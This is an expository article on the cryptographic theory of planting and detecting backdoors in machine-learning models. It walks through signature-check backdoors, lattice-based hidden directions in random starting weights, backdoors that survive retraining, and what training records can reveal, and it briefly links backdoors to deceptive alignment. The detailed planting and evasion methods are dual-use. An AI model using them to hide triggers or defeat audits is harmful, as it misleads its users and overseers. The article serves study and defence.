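# Detecting planted backdoors from a finished model and from its training history

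## What a planted backdoor is and what a defender may see

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a deliberate, hidden change that alters the model's output on special inputs and leaves its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The attacker can produce these inputs at will and intends that nobody else can. Security researchers have experimented with planting and detecting backdoors since at least 2017, and each new detector leads them to design backdoors that evade it.

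Since 2022 cryptographers have proved that a defender who holds only the finished model cannot find certain backdoors in any feasible amount of time. The finished model is the trained model with all its weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) but no account of how it was made. In other results the defender has more information and sometimes succeeds. That information can come from the training record, which is whatever somebody kept while making the model, such as data, code, random numbers and intermediate weights. No published theorem establishes in general whether the training record could distinguish a model that learned its behaviour from a program that someone deliberately scrambled.

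### A bank outsources its loan model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts with the example of a bank that wants a classifier, a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and the classes are "approve" and "refuse". The bank hires an outside company, which the paper calls Snoogle, to train the classifier. When the bank receives the model, it measures how often the model is right on held-out data, meaning applications that were not used in training.

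Testing a model on held-out applications measures its accuracy well but is likely to miss rare misbehavior. If the model misbehaves on one application in a billion, a check on 10,000 held-out applications has about one chance in 100,000 of including one of them. Snoogle, however, can build such an application itself. In the paper's story, it sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells paying customers which few details to alter (the last digits of the requested amount, say) so that the bank's model approves the loan. The altered application is a trigger, which is an input or a change to an input that activates the backdoor. Snoogle works out the alteration using a secret key, which is information the bank doesn't have.

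Honestly trained models also have weak spots like this, called adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly from ordinary ones and that the model gets wrong. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a calculation for the case where inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. If a classifier errs on only 1% of the strings, almost every string is within some small multiple of √n bit flips of an error, which means a few hundred flips for strings of 10,000 bits. A planted backdoor can need far fewer flips, and it can work on every input rather than almost every one. Even if the honest training procedure guaranteed models with no adversarial examples, a malicious trainer could, in the settings that Goldwasser and colleagues study, return a model that looks just like a guaranteed one but has an adversarial example next to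 every input.

### Train, Backdoor, Activate

The formal definition in the 2022 paper has three algorithms. They share a distribution D of labelled examples and a security parameter n, which one can picture as the length of the secret key. The classifier outputs either −1 or +1.

- Train is the honest procedure. It draws examples from D and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor is the tampered procedure. It draws examples from the same D and returns a classifier ĥ together with a secret key.
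- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a trigger x′. The distance between x and x′ stays within a fixed bound γ, and ĥ(x′) = −ĥ(x), so the answer flips.

The description so far also covers backdoors that are easy to detect. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution D, nobody without the key can tell the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns.

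The words "with respect to Train" mean that a tampered model is compared with the models the honest procedure produces. It must therefore be about as accurate as an honest model, since otherwise the bank's accuracy test would separate the two, and so triggers must be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs. A strange-looking tampered model is also easier to hide if the honest procedure already produces strange-looking models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make this criticism of an earlier construction, whose honest models must themselves contain obfuscated circuits, which are programs rewritten to conceal how they work. A proof of that kind may be correct but have little bearing on the networks people actually train.

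"Nobody can tell" also needs a meaning, and the literature uses two.

The more common meaning limits the defender's computing time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. At n = 100, an algorithm with n³ steps takes a million of them, while trying every key of 100 bits takes about 10³⁰. Call a quantity negligible if, for large enough n, it falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p: 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n² is not. Now let A be any test that reads a model and outputs 1 when it suspects tampering. The honest and tampered models are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time A,

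|Pr[A(ĥ) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ a negligible function of n.

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training and of the test. A backdoor that meets this condition is computationally undetectable. A defender with unlimited time might still find it, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, usually an assumption that cryptographers already rely on for encryption or signatures.

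The other meaning drops the time limit and compares the two distributions of models directly. If ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the probability densities of the honest and tampered models, their total variation distance is

½ ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx.

It equals 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. No test, however slow, can achieve a gap between the two probabilities above that is larger than this distance. For example, if a fair coin toss decides whether the bank receives an honest or a tampered model, and the distance is 0.02, the best possible test guesses right 51% of the time. When the distance is small, the backdoor is statistically undetectable. This definition is stronger than the computational one in that it also covers slow tests, but it does not strictly imply it, because the computational definition requires a negligible gap. A distance that shrinks like 1/√n approaches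 zero but is not negligible, so a fast test could in principle keep a slight advantage that the computational definition forbids.

Neither definition specifies what access the test has to the model. A test with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can read the model's full description, meaning every weight and connection. Here the terms describe the defender's access, though security papers often use them for the attacker's. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give both kinds of test the training data as an extra input, so even their black-box defender knows what the model learned from. The 2022 paper defines a kind of access weaker than black-box, in which the defender learns only averages over the data distribution, such as an error rate. A bank that looks only at a model's accuracy score has this kind of access.

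### Static detection, run-time detection, removal

Static detection means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without having a suspect input. The bank tries this on the day the model arrives. Run-time detection means deciding whether a particular input, received while the model is in use, is a trigger. The bank tries this each time a customer applies.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, built their theory around run-time detection because the 2022 constructions had already shown that static detection can be infeasible. They note that a run-time detector amounts to one more chance to modify the model after the attacker has finished, which is enough if the attacker gets only one turn. Unlike a static defender, a run-time defender also receives any trigger the attacker uses. However, the run-time defender must reach a verdict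 before the loan decision goes out, and a false alarm affects a real customer.

A defender can also skip detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some kinds of data, a defender can remove any backdoor without learning whether there was one.

Static and run-time detection both start from the finished model. Run-time detection also uses an input the model receives in deployment, but that input gives no information about the model's training. Both therefore count as detection at deployment, and if run-time detection succeeds where static detection fails, that is not yet evidence that training history helps.

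### What the defender may hold

Who wins depends heavily on what the defender gets to look at. The possibilities run roughly from least to most:

1. Queries. The bank can submit applications and read the decisions.
2. Weights. The bank can read every number in the model.
3. A live input. An application arrives that may or may not be a trigger, and the bank can study it alongside the model.
4. Training data. The bank holds the examples that went into training, or that the company claims went in.
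5. A verified run of the training code. The company supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and the bank can check the proof with much less work than repeating the training.
6. The values of the random coins. Training uses up random numbers, for example as starting weights, and the bank receives those numbers.
7. The source of the coins. The bank knows what procedure produced the numbers, perhaps because it drew them itself.
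8. The attacker's secret. The bank obtains the key, or whatever else the attacker used to build the backdoor.

Each construction and defence in the following sections has a place on this list. The order is approximate. A defender who can only query the model can still receive a live input, so the third entry does not require the second. Training data alone may prove little, because the company can hand over a clean file and train on a different one.

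A verified run closes that gap, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, slides for a guest lecture in the same MIT course, judges that the technique is still far from practical for large models. The proof also shows only that certain code ran on certain data. If the bank relies on somebody else to supply honest data, standard cryptography cannot prevent data poisoning, the corruption of training examples, as Vafa states. And if the bank hired the company for its expertise, there may be no agreed algorithm to check the run against.

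Seeing the random numbers used in training does not tell the bank whether the company drew them at random, just as seeing the order of a pack of cards does not tell a player whether the dealer shuffled it. The company can choose numbers that contain a pattern only it can find. In one of the 2022 constructions, it runs the prescribed code on the prescribed data and tampers only with these numbers, and showing them to the bank afterwards does not reveal the backdoor. Control over the source of the numbers would help, and the paper lists three ways to get it: the bank supplies the numbers, the company proves that it sampled them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

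The same list can also be used to describe what the attacker controls. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues name four things that an attacker may be able to alter: the training data, the randomness, the training algorithm, and the model itself. Snoogle can initially alter all four. If the training run is verified and uses the bank's own data, Snoogle can alter only the randomness, and if the random coins come from a trusted source, it can't alter that either. A stranger who adds bad examples to a public dataset controls only a share of the data. So when the defender succeeds in one result and fails in another, the cause may be a weaker attacker rather than a better-informed defender, and it is worth checking which.

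That caution also applies to the phrase "training-time against deployment-time", which describes a pattern across several results, not a single theorem. The results concern different classes of model and rest on different assumptions. The run-time game of Christiano and colleagues, for example, requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, while the definition of Train, Backdoor and Activate does not. The pattern also has exceptions. Some defenders with nothing from training win if the model is simple enough, and some who have the data, a verified run and the coin values still lose.

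Christiano and his co-authors worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's post about their paper, suggests only that information about training can "perhaps" make run-time detection feasible where it otherwise would not be. Under a separate set of assumptions, Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned examples, a white-box defender with as many labelled triggers as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that recognises them. Those labelled triggers are closer to a large collection of live inputs than to a training record.

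## A digital signature check added to a model

The simplest construction in the 2022 paper runs a second program alongside any finished classifier. This program checks the input for a valid digital signature. If it finds one, it sets the output. Otherwise, the original classifier does.

A digital signature scheme lets one person sign messages in a way that anyone can check but no one else can forge. It has three algorithms. The first randomly generates two keys: a signing key, which the owner keeps secret, and a verification key, which the owner can publish. The second, Sign, takes the signing key and a message and returns a string of bits called a signature. The third, Verify, takes the verification key, a message and a supposed signature, and accepts or rejects the signature.

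Security is defined against a forger who has the verification key and can ask the owner to sign any messages. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every polynomial-time forger has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that the owner did not supply. A new valid signature on a message the owner has already signed therefore counts as a forgery.

Digital signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Bogdanov and colleagues call this the minimal cryptographic assumption. It is much weaker than the assumptions behind most other constructions in this literature.

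### From a checksum to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version that uses no cryptography. They divide the input's coordinates into n groups, where n might be 2048, and choose a string v of n random bits. Each group produces one bit, which is 1 if the number of non-negative coordinates in the group is odd and 0 if it is even. If the resulting string equals v, the altered network outputs the sign of one chosen coordinate. Otherwise, it outputs whatever the original network would.

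Any given input matches v with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a tester who only sends queries will practically never find a match. Someone who knows v can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group, plus one more to choose the answer. But v is stored in the network, so anyone who reads the network can make triggers too. So can anyone who collects enough triggers.

A signature scheme fixes this, because the key that recognises a signature does not help anyone to produce one. The construction splits each input, a string of bits, into three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The last part, σ, is as long as a signature, say n bits. The middle part, y, is a single bit, and w is everything else. If h is the original model and vk the verification key, the altered model is

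h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The signing key is the attacker's secret key. To make a trigger, the attacker sets y to 0 to get the answer +1 or to 1 to get −1, signs the pair (w, y), and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, however long the input is.

The input needs room for a signature. Commonly used signatures take hundreds of bits, more than the last digits of a loan amount can hold, so the bank's five-field application form is poorly suited to this construction. A photograph is better suited because it has many pixels. The construction has no other requirements for the model. It works for every training procedure, and Snoogle can apply it after training without having seen the training data.

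### What testing cannot find

If a tester finds an input on which h and h̃ disagree, then by the formula, σ is a valid signature on the rest of the input. The tester has produced this signature without the signing key, which is a forgery, so an efficient tester has only a negligible chance of finding such an input.

The argument still works if the tester reads the full description of h̃. The description includes the verification key, but the forger in the definition of unforgeability already has that key, and nothing else in h̃ depends on the signing key.

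Black-box undetectability follows. Until somebody submits a valid signature, h̃ gives exactly the answers that h would give.

The same reasoning limits tests of robustness. Suppose an honest training procedure always returned models free of adversarial examples, and a fast test approved all such models and rejected all others. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this test would distinguish h from h̃, because it would approve h and reject h̃. No such test can work by queries alone. A test that reads the model might succeed by detecting the signature check, but not by producing an adversarial example, because that would again require forging a signature.

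The proof assumes that inputs are strings of bits, but neural networks usually accept real numbers. The 2022 paper suggests reading a bit from the sign of each coordinate, which requires a function that jumps from 0 to 1. Many networks use ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which has no jumps, so functions built from it by addition and scaling have none either. *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk by Shamir, Gerault and colleagues on how cryptography behaves inside such networks, shows that the difference matters.

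In their example, a tester searches for the one string of bits on which a function outputs 1. For three bits, the function ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) equals 1 at 101 and 0 at the other seven strings. With n bits, a tester who may only submit bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ queries to find the string, but one who may submit any real numbers needs n. Each of these n queries sets every coordinate to 0.5 and then raises a different one by n. The output is positive exactly when the raised coordinate is 1 in the string.

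A network that checks signatures correctly on bits might therefore accept a "signature" made of other numbers, which a tester could find without the signing key. Shamir and his co-authors fix this by adding a few layers that round each coordinate to a bit and force the output to 0 whenever a coordinate lies between about one third and two thirds. Any real-valued forgery would then yield an ordinary one. The published paper, *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to any cryptographic function, but its proof assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) used rounding errors to extract the whole 128-bit key from a protected encryption network in 128 queries. They blocked that attack with a small change, but whether the construction has any guarantee in finite precision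 remains open. Their attack concerns encryption, and none of these papers reports a forged signature of this kind. Still, the theorem that no tester can find a differing input applies to bits, and an implementer has to work to keep it true of a real network.

### Triggers that nobody else can copy

Suppose the bank's fraud department seizes a hundred doctored applications. If the backdoor uses a checksum, the department might learn from them how to make more. Digital signatures prevent this, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

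The definition of non-replicability compares two people who lack the signing key. Both have the backdoored model h̃, but only the first can request triggers for inputs of her choice. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that h̃ classifies differently, and the first may not submit a trigger she was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for any efficient strategy the first person might use, the second has one that succeeds almost as often. The definition has to be comparative because the original model h may have adversarial examples of its own, which anyone might find.

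In the proof, the second person imitates the first. He generates his own pair of keys, puts his verification key into the model in place of Snoogle's, and uses his signing key to make all the triggers that the first person's strategy calls for. When the strategy outputs its pair of inputs, neither can contain a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The pair must therefore exploit an ordinary weakness of h, and it works just as well against the original h̃.

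This benefits Snoogle commercially because its signatures cover everything else in the application, so one customer cannot pass a signature on to another. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), which builds on the same theorem, allows the signed message to be a single feature of the input. Such a signature would also be valid for any other input with that feature.

### Reading the model, or verifying how it was made

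Non-replicability stops the bank from making triggers but not from recognising them. Anybody who finds the verification key in the model can run Verify on each incoming application, or delete the check and keep the original classifier.

The construction in the 2022 paper does not hide the signature check. Honest training would not normally produce a classifier with a signature verifier attached, so a test that examines the model's structure can tell h̃ from h. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable but not white-box undetectable, though reading the model still does not let anyone find a trigger.

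A planter could make the check less conspicuous. The paper's appendix uses a scheme that verifies a signature by testing whether several linear equations hold modulo q. Sine functions handle the modular arithmetic, and the whole check fits in four layers. Adding it to a network of depth d gives one of depth max(d, 4), so a network with at least four layers gets no deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues expect the result to look more natural, but could not prove it white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) achieves both properties by obfuscating the final network.

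A human reader might not notice a check even if it is unhidden. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a study in which 14 people reviewed the code of two image-and-text models, each in a clean and a backdoored version. Before any warning, most preferred the backdoored version of both models. After being warned that a backdoor might be present, one of the 14 found it in one model, and nobody found it in the other. Several flagged harmless components instead. The study is small, and its backdoors did not use signatures, but it suggests that code reviewers can miss a backdoor that is easy to detect in the mathematical sense. Automated tools might do better.

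The training data would not help the bank, because Snoogle can train honestly on clean data and attach the check afterwards. A verified run of the agreed training code does help, because that code outputs h and Snoogle cannot prove that it outputs h̃. The bank can therefore exclude this backdoor without knowing anything about signatures, although the same proof would not exclude a backdoor placed in the random coins. The agreed code must also be clean. If Snoogle wrote the code and included the check in it, the proof will confirm only that the code ran, and the bank would have to read the code to find the check.

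### Training the model further

A bank that can neither read the model nor verify its training might try to break any backdoor by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. A signature with one wrong bit is normally invalid, so noise that changes σ would usually disable the trigger. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and if Snoogle knows roughly how much the bank will add, it can store the signature in an error-correcting code, a redundant format that tolerates some changed bits.

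Another way is to continue training on the bank's own data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly replaces the weights w with w − η∇ℓ(w). Here ℓ is the loss (a measure of the model's errors), η is the step size, and the gradient ∇ℓ(w) gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. If a weight's entry in the gradient is zero, the weight does not change.

The bank's data contain no valid signatures, so the check rejects every input during the new training. If the check ends in a threshold or a ReLU, small changes to its weights do not change its output, so the gradient for those weights is zero. The rest of the model learns from the new data while the check stays unchanged.

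Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any network N of depth d has a counterpart N′ of depth d + 1 that gives the same output on every input and has zero gradient for every loss. N′ is larger than N only by a constant factor, and building it takes time proportional to the size of N.

The construction puts three copies of N side by side and adds one unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the new unit outputs 1 if the three outputs add up to at least 3/2. If a single weight changes in one of the copies, at most one vote changes, and the other two still agree. If the change is in the last unit, the three votes are all equal, so their sum is 0 or 3, and any threshold strictly between those values gives the same result. The weight on one vote can also change from 1 to any value above −1/2 without affecting the output. A small change to any single weight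 therefore leaves the output the same, so every entry of the gradient is zero, and by the chain rule this holds for any loss computed from the output. The output stays the same for any change to one weight smaller than 3/2, so rounding errors in the gradient don't affect this result.

The theorem is less alarming than it may sound. Its proof concerns units that output 0 or 1. In networks of such units, most small changes to a weight have no effect, which is one reason people seldom train them by gradient descent. The proof does not cover a loss with a separate penalty on the size of the weights, because that penalty has its own gradient. A network in which no weight changes during training would also look odd to anyone who tried to train it. The version in which only the check stays unchanged is probably more useful to Snoogle.

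A verified run of the original training would have excluded the backdoor, but the backdoor can survive any amount of honest training afterwards. If the bank continues the training, it could keep a perfect record of its own part, including all the data, code, random coins and intermediate weights, and the signature check would appear in that record only as some numbers that never changed.

Further training removes some backdoors but not others. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compared three kinds in a model that was trained to classify German traffic signs, then trained further on a smaller set of Belgian signs. A backdoor learned from poisoned data faded slowly. One written into the weights by hand was gone after a single pass through the new data. The third, built into the network's structure, remained after many passes. Structural backdoors can even survive clean retraining,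 according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025). A bank that kept Snoogle's model code could train every weight from scratch and still have the backdoor.

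## A backdoor placed in the random starting weights

A bank can find the signature check by reading its model, or rule it out by having the training run verified. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction evades both defences. In it, Snoogle runs the agreed code on the agreed data, adds nothing to the model, and changes only how it generates the random numbers that training starts from.

### A frozen random layer

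The construction applies to Random Fourier Features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method produces a network with one hidden layer. It requires less computation than the kernel methods it substitutes for, which classify an input by its similarity to known examples.

The trainer fills the hidden layer with random numbers. Each of its m units gets a vector gᵢ of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, one for each coordinate of the input, and an offset bᵢ between 0 and 1. The unit turns an input x into a single number, a feature:

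φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results. The hidden layer then stays frozen. The trainer learns only one output weight wᵢ for each feature, using any method that finds a good linear rule, and the finished classifier is

h(x) = sgn(Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x)),

where sgn gives the sign, +1 or −1.

The quantity ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is the phase of the unit, measured in full turns. Adding a whole number to the phase leaves the cosine unchanged, while adding one half reverses its sign. Snoogle therefore wants a vector s for which every ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is a whole number plus one half, because adding s to any input would then reverse the sign of every feature.

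Honestly drawn weights normally have no such vector, because s would have to meet m conditions and m is larger than the number of coordinates in s. Snoogle therefore picks s first and then draws weights for which s meets the conditions.

### A hidden direction

The hard part is doing this without leaving a pattern that the bank could find. Snoogle relies on a relative of Learning With Errors, a problem on which cryptographers base encryption. In Learning With Errors, the task is to find a secret list of whole numbers from many linear equations that the list satisfies only approximately. One equation might be 3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 4, in arithmetic that wraps around at 17. The elimination method taught in school would quickly solve exact equations, but nobody knows a fast method for long lists when the equations contain small errors.

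Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with real ones. Their problem, Continuous Learning With Errors or CLWE, has a secret direction u, which is a vector of length 1. Each sample is a pair (y, z), in which y is a vector of normal draws and

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here γ is a fixed scale, e is a small normal error of width β, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to find u, or just to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is uniformly random and independent of y.

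We now keep only the samples in which z is close to ½, and discard z. The remaining vectors y still look like normal draws, but if s = γu, each ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus a half. The vectors therefore lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to u and 1/γ apart, which is why researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Snoogle uses such vectors as its hidden weights and keeps s as its secret key.

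A form with five fields is too short for this construction, so suppose the bank's classifier reads 10,000 numbers that summarise a customer's transactions. Snoogle picks 100 of these coordinates at random, makes s non-zero only there, and scales it to length 2√100 = 20. It draws ordinary normal weights on the other 9,900 coordinates. For an honest weight vector g, the product ⟨g, s⟩ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and its fractional part could be anything. The product for one of Snoogle's vectors is spread just as widely but falls close to 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and so on. Anyone who has s can see this pattern at once, but the bank doesn't have s, so it doesn't know which of the countless directions in the weights to check.

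Goldwasser and colleagues allow an even sparser key, with as few as d^(1/c) non-zero coordinates for any constant c. The proof then relies on the pancakes problem being hard in that smaller number of dimensions, so a key with 10 non-zero coordinates would be easy to apply but offer little security.

### From hidden directions to lattices

The evidence that nobody can find the direction quickly comes from lattice problems. A lattice is the set of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors, like the crossing points of a tilted grid. A standard problem is to decide whether the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length l or at least αl long, where α may grow polynomially with the dimension. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this, even on a quantum computer.

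Bruna and colleagues prove that any efficient algorithm for detecting the hidden direction would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating such lattice problems. Their proof requires γ to be at least 2√n in n dimensions, which determines the length of Snoogle's key, and the ratio γ/β to grow at most polynomially. The lattice problems are worst-case problems, so the resulting algorithm would have to work on every lattice, including the hardest. Even a detector that worked only on randomly chosen keys, as Snoogle's are, would therefore be a breakthrough against all lattices. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gives a version in which the lattice algorithm runs on an ordinary computer, but a CLWE problem in n dimensions then corresponds to lattices in only √n dimensions.

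The error e is necessary because, without it, Bruna and colleagues recover the direction efficiently with a well-known lattice algorithm. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), polynomial-time attacks still succeed when the error is exponentially small. Snoogle therefore needs errors large enough to prevent these attacks but small enough to keep the products near half-integers. Errors that shrink like a fixed power of the dimension meet both requirements.

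A wider network would not help the bank much either. Each hidden unit supplies another sample from the suspicious distribution, but *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* points out that the hardness result holds for any number of samples, whereas some other detection problems become easy with enough samples.

### Half a turn for every cosine

To make a trigger, Snoogle adds the key to the input: x′ = x + s. Take a unit whose phase is 0.1 on the original input. Its feature is cos(2π · 0.1) = 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is 7.5, the new phase is 7.6 and the feature becomes cos(2π · 7.6) = −0.81. A second unit might have a phase of 0.4 and a feature of −0.81. If its product with s is 3.5, its phase moves to 3.9 and its feature to 0.81. In general,

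cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + s⟩ + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + π(2k + 1)) = −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where k is a whole number that may differ from unit to unit. Every term in the sum Σ wᵢφᵢ(x) changes sign, so the sum does too, and "refuse" becomes "approve". The reverse also holds. A customer whose application the model would have approved anyway should not buy the service.

The products are only close to half-integers, so each feature is slightly off. If every product is within τ of a half-integer and the output weights form a vector of length 1, the total error is at most about 2πτ√m. The classification still flips if the original sum was further from zero than this error. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training leaves such a margin on every input, and Snoogle can choose τ small enough for that margin. The classification of an input very close to the boundary might not flip, but a standard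 search for adversarial examples would work there instead.

This argument holds for any output weights, so Snoogle does not need to know them in advance, and the bank can have them trained however it wants, even with a method that certifies robustness for linear models. Such a method works on the features, and a shift that looks small in the input reverses all the features together. The network also has no component that a network without the backdoor would lack, such as a branch that checks for a trigger.

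In one respect this backdoor is worse for Snoogle than a signature, because anyone who obtains both an application and its doctored version can subtract one from the other to get the key. The key works on every other application. It also gives the bank evidence of tampering, because the products ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ all lie near half-integers.

### Why reading the weights does not help

The proof of white-box undetectability shows how a detector could be used to solve the pancakes problem. Suppose the bank had a fast test that told Snoogle's models from honest ones noticeably better than chance. Someone given m vectors could use it to test whether they are normal draws or pancakes. She places the vectors in the hidden layer, draws the offsets, trains the output weights on the bank's data, and runs the test on the finished network. This network is exactly what honest training produces if the vectors were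 normal, and exactly what Snoogle produces if they were pancakes, so the test distinguishes the two kinds of vectors as well as it distinguishes the two kinds of models. All her steps are fast, so she would have a fast way to detect the hidden direction, and through it a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems.

This covers both known tests and tests that nobody has invented yet. One known test looks for a direction in which the numbers vary unusually much or little. The pancakes change the variation along s only by a tiny amount. Bruna and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the direction this way, from the covariances of the samples, but its running time grows like exp(γ²). With γ = 20 that is exp(400), or about 10¹⁷³. A defender with unlimited time would succeed, so the backdoor is computationally but not statistically undetectable.

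Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with ReLU units. The features are max(⟨gᵢ, x⟩, 0), and the classifier outputs +1 if their average exceeds a threshold. Snoogle draws the weights from a normal distribution with slightly more variance in one secret direction ν, which has few non-zero coordinates, and triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of ν to the input. The larger variance raises the average above the threshold, so the backdoor can only change outputs to +1. Detecting the extra variance is the sparse PCA (principal component analysis) problem of finding a high-variance direction with few non-zero coordinates. This is hard if no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random graph from one with a moderately large hidden group of nodes that are all connected to each other. The key ν gives only a limited advantage, because similar shifts in other directions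 usually cross the threshold in an honest network too. For inputs of length 1, the average is about 0.40. Adding 2ν raises it to about 1.20 if the variance along ν is doubled, while a shift of the same length in almost any direction raises it to about 0.89 in an honest network.

### An implementation in Python

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with two standard numerical libraries. With 64 input coordinates, 1,200 features and a key of 10 non-zero coordinates, the backdoored model was right on 68.8% of inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key flipped 87% of decisions when the permitted distance from a half-integer was 0.1, and more than 99% when they reduced it to 0.001. They found no significant difference from a clean model in six statistical tests, three on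 the weights and three on the model's behaviour, and making the key less sparse did not change this result.

These tests show that the construction works as described, but they provide little evidence about its security. The lattice results describe behavior as the dimension grows, and Collins and colleagues chose their sizes (at most 128 input coordinates and 40 in the key) for convenience. They did not test a detector that adapts its queries to earlier answers, or one that searches logs of past inputs for a recurring shift. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives added noise or further training.

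The theory also leaves open whether the backdoor survives further training. Most networks train their first layer, and if training changed one of the products ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ by a quarter, the key would no longer reverse that feature. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their construction a proof of concept, and ask whether somebody could plant an undetectable backdoor in the starting weights that survives gradient descent.

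A random fake key flipped 49% of decisions in the experiment, so someone without the real key could probably find a shift that works by trying a few at random. Bogdanov and colleagues note that, by their measure of a backdoor's strength, an efficient attacker without the key can outdo the key holder. That does not affect the proof that the tampering is undetectable.

### What an observer of the training gains

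Even if the bank had watched the whole training run, defences that search for poisoned examples would have found none, because the data are the bank's own.

A cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed code would be valid despite the backdoor, because Snoogle did run that code. The intermediate weights don't reveal the backdoor either, because the hidden layer never changes and the agreed code computes the output weights from that layer and the data.

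That leaves the random coins, most of which the bank has already seen in this method, because the hidden weights are the coins or are computed directly from them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor remains undetectable even after the company reveals its randomness. The reason is the same as in the argument about the m vectors. The person who builds a network from them could give the test everything else she used or produced: the data, the offsets, the random choices made while fitting the output weights, and the output weights after each step. If the test succeeded with all this, it would still solve the pancakes problem. A complete training record that begins with the coins already drawn therefore gives the bank no noticeable advantage over having only the finished model.

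The bank could ask for an earlier stage of the record, the uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 that computers often convert into normal draws with a fixed formula. But Snoogle can apply the formula backwards. For a weight of 1.28 it reports 0.90, the number an honest sampler would have converted into 1.28. A fast test that found something wrong with the reported numbers could be used to find something wrong with the weights, so no such test exists if the pancakes problem is hard.

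The honest company and Snoogle differ in how they drew their random weights, and the tampering can't be detected from the weights' values. An observer who saw Snoogle choose s and then draw weights to fit it would immediately know about the backdoor. So would one who could inspect the program that drew the weights and be sure that Snoogle had used it.

### Who draws the numbers

The three remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues propose either prevent the company from choosing the random numbers or make it accountable for its choice.

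The bank can draw the random hidden weights and offsets itself and send them to Snoogle along with the data. With Random Fourier Features, the bank can easily check that Snoogle used them, because the frozen layer should match the bank's list exactly. If a network goes on to train its first layer, the finished model no longer contains the starting values, so the bank would need a verified training run that includes them as inputs. Even with Random Fourier Features, the bank needs a verified run if it wants to know that Snoogle fitted the output weights honestly.

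Alternatively, the company can prove that it sampled the coins correctly. The proof has to cover the sampling procedure, because the values alone are no use. One simple way is for the bank to fix the random number generator beforehand and require the seed, the short input that the generator expands into a long sequence. Snoogle would then have to find a seed that happens to produce pancakes. For any one direction, the chance that 1,200 honest weight vectors all land within 0.1 of a half-integer is 0.2¹²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸³⁹. A 128-bit seed has only about 10³⁸ possible values, and being free to choose the direction afterwards does not improve the odds nearly enough. However, the generator must be sound. Goldwasser and colleagues recall Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator in an American government standard that turned out to have a backdoor.

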